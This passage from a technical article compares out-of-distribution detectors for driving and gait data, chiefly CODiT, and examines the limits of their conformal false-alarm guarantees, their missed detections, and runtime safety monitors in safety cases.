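They compared CODiT with three earlier detectors. Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos published the first in 2020 at Vanderbilt University, where Weimer now works in a different group. Their detector uses an autoencoder to rebuild each frame and takes the error as its non-conformity score. It turns this score into several p-values per frame and combines them in a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The martingale tends to stay low while the inputs are normal but grows quickly if low p-values keep coming. Whether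 the detector raises the alarm depends on a running total over the window. Cai's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents several detectors built on the same conformal framework.

The second detector, by Ramakrishna and colleagues, also uses a martingale but scores each frame by how unusual its compressed form is. Feng and colleagues' detector uses optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, so it can detect unusual movement. However, it works only on video and has no bound on false alarms. The table shows the AUROCs that Kaur and colleagues report in the 2022 version of the CODiT paper.

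| Condition | Cai and Koutsoukos | Ramakrishna and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 53.56% | 92.07% | 84.21% | 99.71% |
| Fog | 52.02% | 41.02% | 86.09% | 99.66% |
| Snow | 53.23% | 97.52% | 95.91% | 96.67% |
| Night | 50.86% | 95.57% | 75.07% | 98.94% |

By AUROC, CODiT is clearly the best in fog, ahead in rain and at night, and narrowly behind in snow. The gap in snow is larger in detection rates. At the fixed threshold the team used to compare them, Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector caught 99.69% of snowy windows and CODiT caught 86.47%.

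The team also measured detection delay, the number of windows between the first OOD window in a drive and the first one the detector catches. CODiT's average delay was zero in fog and snow, 0.15 windows in rain and 1.41 at night. Feng and colleagues' detector took 5.37 windows in fog and 85.4 at night. The measure doesn't count false alarms before the weather changes, so a detector that fired constantly would have a delay of zero.

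Adding weather to footage of the same drives keeps the route and traffic identical, so only the weather differs. But real fog also changes how people drive, and edited footage may contain artifacts that real footage does not. For instance, if the software draws new raindrops in every frame, the flicker could cause errors in a model trained to recognize the order of frames, and CODiT would then be detecting the editing as much as the rain.

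The Vanderbilt detector's scores, all close to random guessing, also need some caution. All four of these detectors use variational autoencoders, which often need careful manual tuning, according to Yang and colleagues' paper on a later detector. A rival team's version of a method may therefore understate what the method can do.

### Stuck cameras, skids and walking patterns

To imitate a stuck camera, the team picked a random moment in each clear test drive and repeated that frame until the end. The detectors that examine frames one at a time did poorly because every frame was normal. CODiT did better than Feng and colleagues' detector, which takes motion into account.

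CODiT also beat that detector on real footage of skidding cars, the closest of these tests to the conditions a vehicle would face. The team split 72 recordings of cars driving straight into 24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing, and also had 100 recordings of skids. The AUROC of 90.78% with all five transformations comes from this footage. It is well below the figures for simulated weather, although CODiT used only 5 p-values per window here rather than 20.

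The last dataset contains measurements of how people walk, rather than images, from 16 healthy people and 27 patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Kaur and colleagues replaced the changes in frame order with filters that keep only fast or slow variations in the signal. With windows of 16 readings, CODiT's AUROC for all patients together was 83.85%, against 76.23% for a simpler detector that the team built for comparison. CODiT scored lower than that detector only on ALS patients at that window length (68.62% against 78.25%), and scored higher on them with windows of 18 or 20 readings. All the normal test data came from five people, so a different five might have given quite different results.

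Judging a whole trace may be more useful than warning about one window. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT to traces of any length by computing Fisher's value for each window and merging the values, for example by taking their harmonic mean.

### Tests by other groups

CODiT did badly in a test on industrial data. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) used current and voltage recordings from arc welding. They trained on joints where the metal sheets overlap and treated T-shaped joints as OOD. CODiT scored 0.22 ± 0.06, while their own method, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next part of the signal, scored 0.35 ± 0.08.

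These scores are not AUROCs. The team devised a measure based on how well a classifier tells good welds from bad ones:

score = (1.5 × F_familiar − F_unfamiliar) / (1.5 × F_familiar),

where F is the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. If the classifier does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar data, the result is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The winning score of 0.35 is barely above that, so the test is weak evidence for either method. Hahn and colleagues also describe CODiT's score as based on reconstruction, when it is really the error in guessing a transformation, which leaves some doubt about how closely their version follows the original. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that CODiT's success on driving and walking data will carry over to other signals.

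In a broader comparison, *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three kinds of added weather and four adversarial attacks. Detectors that measure an input's distance from the training data did best, closely followed by those that estimate how probable the input is. Detectors that rebuild the image were less consistent, which fits the Vanderbilt detector's poor results in the CODiT tests. None of the benchmark's four categories of detector is defined by how a model responds to transformations, so the benchmark does not show where iDECODe or CODiT would rank.

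## What do the false-alarm guarantees promise, and do they make a system safe?

The conformal guarantee behind iDECODe and CODiT keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε. It does not limit missed detections, and even a small ε can allow many false alarms.

A detector that tests 30 new windows a second at ε = 0.05 may raise 30 × 60 × 0.05 = 90 false alarms a minute on average. These would probably come in bursts, since overlapping windows look much alike, but the average would be the same. Reducing the average to one false alarm an hour would require an ε of about 1 in 108,000. A detector that relies on a single p-value would then need at least 108,000 calibration examples before any input could trigger it.

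When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector catches 90% of them, and ε is 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and cause 90 alarms, while the other 9,900 cause up to 495. If they cause 495, about 85% of all alarms are false. This share is the false discovery rate, which ε does not limit.

The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets, but an installed detector uses only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the formula for how the true false-alarm rate varies between sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, the rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets. With only 20 examples, it exceeds 10% for about one set in eight. For certification, they recommend a stricter correction that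 makes the limit hold for the particular set used, with a chosen probability.

### CODiT's independence assumption

CODiT's false-alarm limit depends on Fisher's formula, which is exact only for independent p-values. Kaur and colleagues argue that the n p-values are independent because each one uses a freshly drawn transformation and its own random set of calibration windows.

But all n p-values are computed from the same window. A normal but slightly odd window, such as one from a sharp bend, will probably cause model errors under several transformations, and its p-values will then be low together. The calibration windows also come from the same few drives each time. Drawing fresh calibration windows makes the p-values independent for a given window and given drives, but the theorem requires independence across all the normal windows that might occur.

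In the extreme case, all n p-values equal the same number p. The alarm rate for this case can be calculated from Fisher's formula, although the result is not a measured rate. CODiT raises an alarm at ε = 0.05 if −2n ln p exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom.

- For n = 5 the percentile is 18.31, so the alarm sounds when p is below e^(−1.831), or 0.16. A normal window has such a p-value about 16% of the time.
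- For n = 20 the percentile is 55.76, the cut-off for p is 0.25, and the false-alarm rate is about 25%.

Real p-values will not be identical, but even mild dependence can raise the false-alarm rate substantially when n is large. If the logarithms of 20 p-values had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the variance of their sum would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what Fisher's formula assumes. A chi-square approximation with the corrected variance then gives a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

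Kaur and colleagues' tests suggest that the dependence was not severe for n = 5. They repeatedly split 48 recordings of normal driving into 34 for calibration and 14 for testing, and the average false-alarm rate stayed close to ε for values from 0.05 to 0.5. However, they calibrated on about 862 overlapping windows, while the theorem requires one window per recording. When they used one window from each of 14 recordings, the rate was far below ε. With so few windows, every p-value is a multiple of 1/15, which makes the detector less likely to raise an alarm and can hide the effect of dependence. Both tests used n = 5, whereas the main driving results used n = 20 and the walking results used n = 100.

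CODiT's ability to work with very few calibration drives also depends on its p-values being independent. With 13 drives, a normal window has a 1-in-14 chance of getting the lowest possible p-value. If all n p-values were identical, a detector that raised an alarm only when all were at that minimum would still have a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. Therefore, no sensible way of combining the p-values can raise alarms at ε = 0.05 and keep the false-alarm rate within that limit under every kind of dependence.

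### Dependence along a drive

The theorem covers only a single window. Extending it to a sequence would require an independent calibration set for each new window, which is too slow for real-time use, so Kaur and colleagues reuse fixed sets. They expect the average false-alarm rate to match ε or even exceed it.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied what happens when many inputs are tested against the same calibration data. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it should, so the p-values of different inputs rise and fall together. This makes Fisher's test, which combines the p-values, invalid even though each p-value is valid on its own. With three times as many inputs as calibration examples, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

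In the 2021 talk *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with Conformal P-values*, co-author Lei gives a corrected threshold that allows for a spread √(1 + m/k) times as wide, where m is the number of inputs and k the number of calibration examples. The 20.5% figure does not apply to CODiT, which computes many p-values for one window rather than one for each of many inputs. But the same mechanism can affect CODiT, since all of its calibration windows come from one small pool of drives.

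The 2024 journal version, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees*, compares four ways of merging the Fisher values of a trace's windows, which depend on one another. The simplest, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the smallest value by the number of windows, m. This keeps the false-alarm probability at or below ε under any dependence between windows, because the chance that at least one of m valid p-values falls below ε/m is at most m × ε/m = ε. But each window's Fisher value still has to be valid, which requires its n p-values to be independent.

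Yang and colleagues avoid Fisher's formula because frames in a sequence depend on one another. Their detector stores a small set of typical training images, called memories, and scores each new frame by its distance from the nearest memory. This distance approximates how different two images look to a person. The detector then takes the harmonic mean of the p-values in a window, n / Σ(1/pᵢ), and compares it with a critical value.

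If all the p-values are identical, the harmonic mean equals that p-value, so the extreme case in which Fisher's formula fails causes no problem here. The critical value comes from an approximation, though, so the method is robust to dependence but can still be affected by it.

In a simulated test with a model trained in light rain, the memory-based detector, using 141 memories, flagged all 74 drives in heavy rain and none of the 26 normal ones. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector, which had performed close to chance in the CODiT tests, also flagged all 74 but raised two false alarms. The memory-based detector can also highlight the parts of a frame that differ most from the nearest memory, which helps an engineer see what caused the alarm.

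### Missed detections

An engineer cannot limit the miss rate using normal data alone, because it depends on which OOD inputs the system encounters. Lei notes that the miss rate can be controlled with labelled OOD samples. That limit would apply only to inputs like those samples, so calibrating on fog would not guarantee a limit on misses in snow.

Recent benchmarks show that a detector with an ordinary false-alarm rate can miss most unfamiliar inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses OOD images found within ImageNet's own validation set. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, every detector built on a conventionally trained classifier also accepted most of the OOD images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies models trained on a single kind of image. One detector missed 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of unfamiliar images from the model's own domain, a problem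 the paper calls "largely unsolved".

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that unnoticed outliers in the calibration set usually lower the false-alarm rate but make real outliers harder to detect. Suppose that 5 of 100 calibration examples are foggy images with very high scores. At ε = 0.05, a new input then sets off the alarm only if it scores higher than at least one of those five. Deleting every suspicious example would also remove unusual normal ones, which can push the false-alarm rate above ε. Bashari and colleagues suggest having a person check a limited number of the highest-scoring examples and remove only the confirmed outliers.

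Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that many misses are unavoidable for detectors based on classifiers. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and those features may not separate them from a new one. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether detectors based on it could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

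They also trained a simple classifier on the internal responses to both normal and OOD images, which gave it information that no real detector has. It still could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder collections, so a better score would not solve the problem for those networks. Detectors based on low confidence can also mistake an ambiguous normal image for an OOD one.

This argument does not apply directly to iDECODe's image model, which does not classify objects, but its weak results on CIFAR-100 suggest a similar gap.

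Some poor results come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced one such result to a class that the model had seen in training but the benchmark counted as OOD. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, not as a rebuttal. That seems right, because a network that never learned the relevant information is harder to fix than a mislabelled class.

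### What a monitor adds to a safety case

Engineers usually justify a safety-critical system with a safety case, a structured argument backed by documented evidence. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that this argument applies to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. Outside that domain, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold, so the system needs some way to detect that it has left, which a monitor can provide.

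The training data may not cover the whole design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be missing from what the model learned. An OOD alarm could be useful in both cases, but the remedies differ, because the developers never promised to handle the Chinese sign, whereas the European sign exposes a gap in the training data.

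Mathematical proofs are limited in the same way. Weimer helped build Verisig, a tool that checks a neural-network controller by computing a set that contains every state a model of the whole system can reach. If the set for a car model contains no collisions, the modelled car is safe, but only for the starting positions, dynamics and sensor readings in the model. The proof does not cover sensor faults that the engineers left out.

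For cameras, even stating what to prove is hard because, as Yang and colleagues point out, nobody has a good definition of correct behaviour over all possible images. A runtime monitor can supply evidence when a proof is unavailable or its assumptions may have failed, though the monitor's detection rate limits how good that evidence is.

### Predicting danger directly

An unfamiliar input may be harmless. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They trained a small neural network to control the cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the cart's movements became very unlike those in training, yet the pole stayed up, so an OOD alarm would have flagged many safe runs as dangerous. The controller coped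 well with changes in mass but did worse under stronger gravity.

Kaur, Lee and their coauthors, who do not include Weimer, propose predicting safety violations instead of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They describe a monitor for a small simulated racing car.

1. A neural network takes the car's last five states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to a wall and subtracts the required 0.3 metres. The result is the predicted safety margin.
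3. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than C, an allowance for prediction error based on past errors.
4. Once the five steps have passed, it compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts C.

The adjustment uses adaptive conformal prediction, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021. The monitor keeps a working error level δₜ and updates it by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

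where δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. A lower δₜ gives a larger C. With the team's values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each excessive error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each acceptable one raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one error in ten is excessive, whatever distribution the inputs come from.

Unlike the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one still holds when the data change, but it concerns a long-run average. After T steps, the share of steps on which C was large enough can fall short of the 90% target by up to (δ + γ)/(Tγ), which is 21/T here. The longest run in the racing-car test was 200 steps, so the guarantee there is that C was large enough at least 79.5% of the time. The failures may also cluster where they matter most. Lin and colleagues report sudden drops in measured safety when the car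 reached difficult places such as sharp corners.

They tested the monitor on a controller that steers using 21 LIDAR (laser distance) readings. The controller came from a verification case study that Weimer had co-authored. They also tested the monitor on a simulated race car in traffic. The table gives recall, the share of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

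| Condition | Prediction alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LIDAR readings missing | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Heavy LIDAR noise | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Up to five other vehicles | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The full monitor predicted nearly all violations, on average more than 4.7 steps ahead out of a possible five. But 41% of its alarms in traffic were false, and its recall with missing LIDAR readings depended heavily on retraining with data from the changed conditions. That data would not be available the first time a car had such a fault, so the recall without retraining, 0.56, is probably a better guide to that case. Lin and colleagues compared the monitor with other ways of allowing for prediction error, not with an OOD detector such as CODiT.

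### The case for keeping OOD alarms

In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) base a research programme on this argument. They criticise the "detect and abstain" approach, in which a learned component stops making decisions when its input looks unfamiliar, and cite iDECODe as an example. They warn that needless alarms can wear people down until they stop responding, citing a 2022 paper on medical alarms that Weimer co-authored. And if no human is available to take over, abstaining leaves the system without a decision.

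Their alternative is to monitor safety directly and repair the input where possible, such as by removing noise from an image before it reaches the classifier. Lee and Lin's project poster, *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports recovering up to 14.21% of average accuracy this way. The tests behind this figure used image classifiers, not moving vehicles.

The objection to abstaining is persuasive, but abstaining is only one possible response to an alarm. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers plan the response in advance, including what the system does immediately and how to assess the alarm's significance. A car that gets an OOD alarm could slow down or rely more on another sensor instead of giving up control.

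OOD detectors could also help catch failures that direct safety monitoring misses. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. In fog, or with a stuck camera, that assumption may be the first thing to fail. Yang and colleagues describe an emergency braking system, trained only with cars ahead of it, that misjudged the distance to a bike and crashed. A safety monitor that relied on the same network would have received the same wrong distance, but an OOD detector could have flagged the image as unfamiliar.
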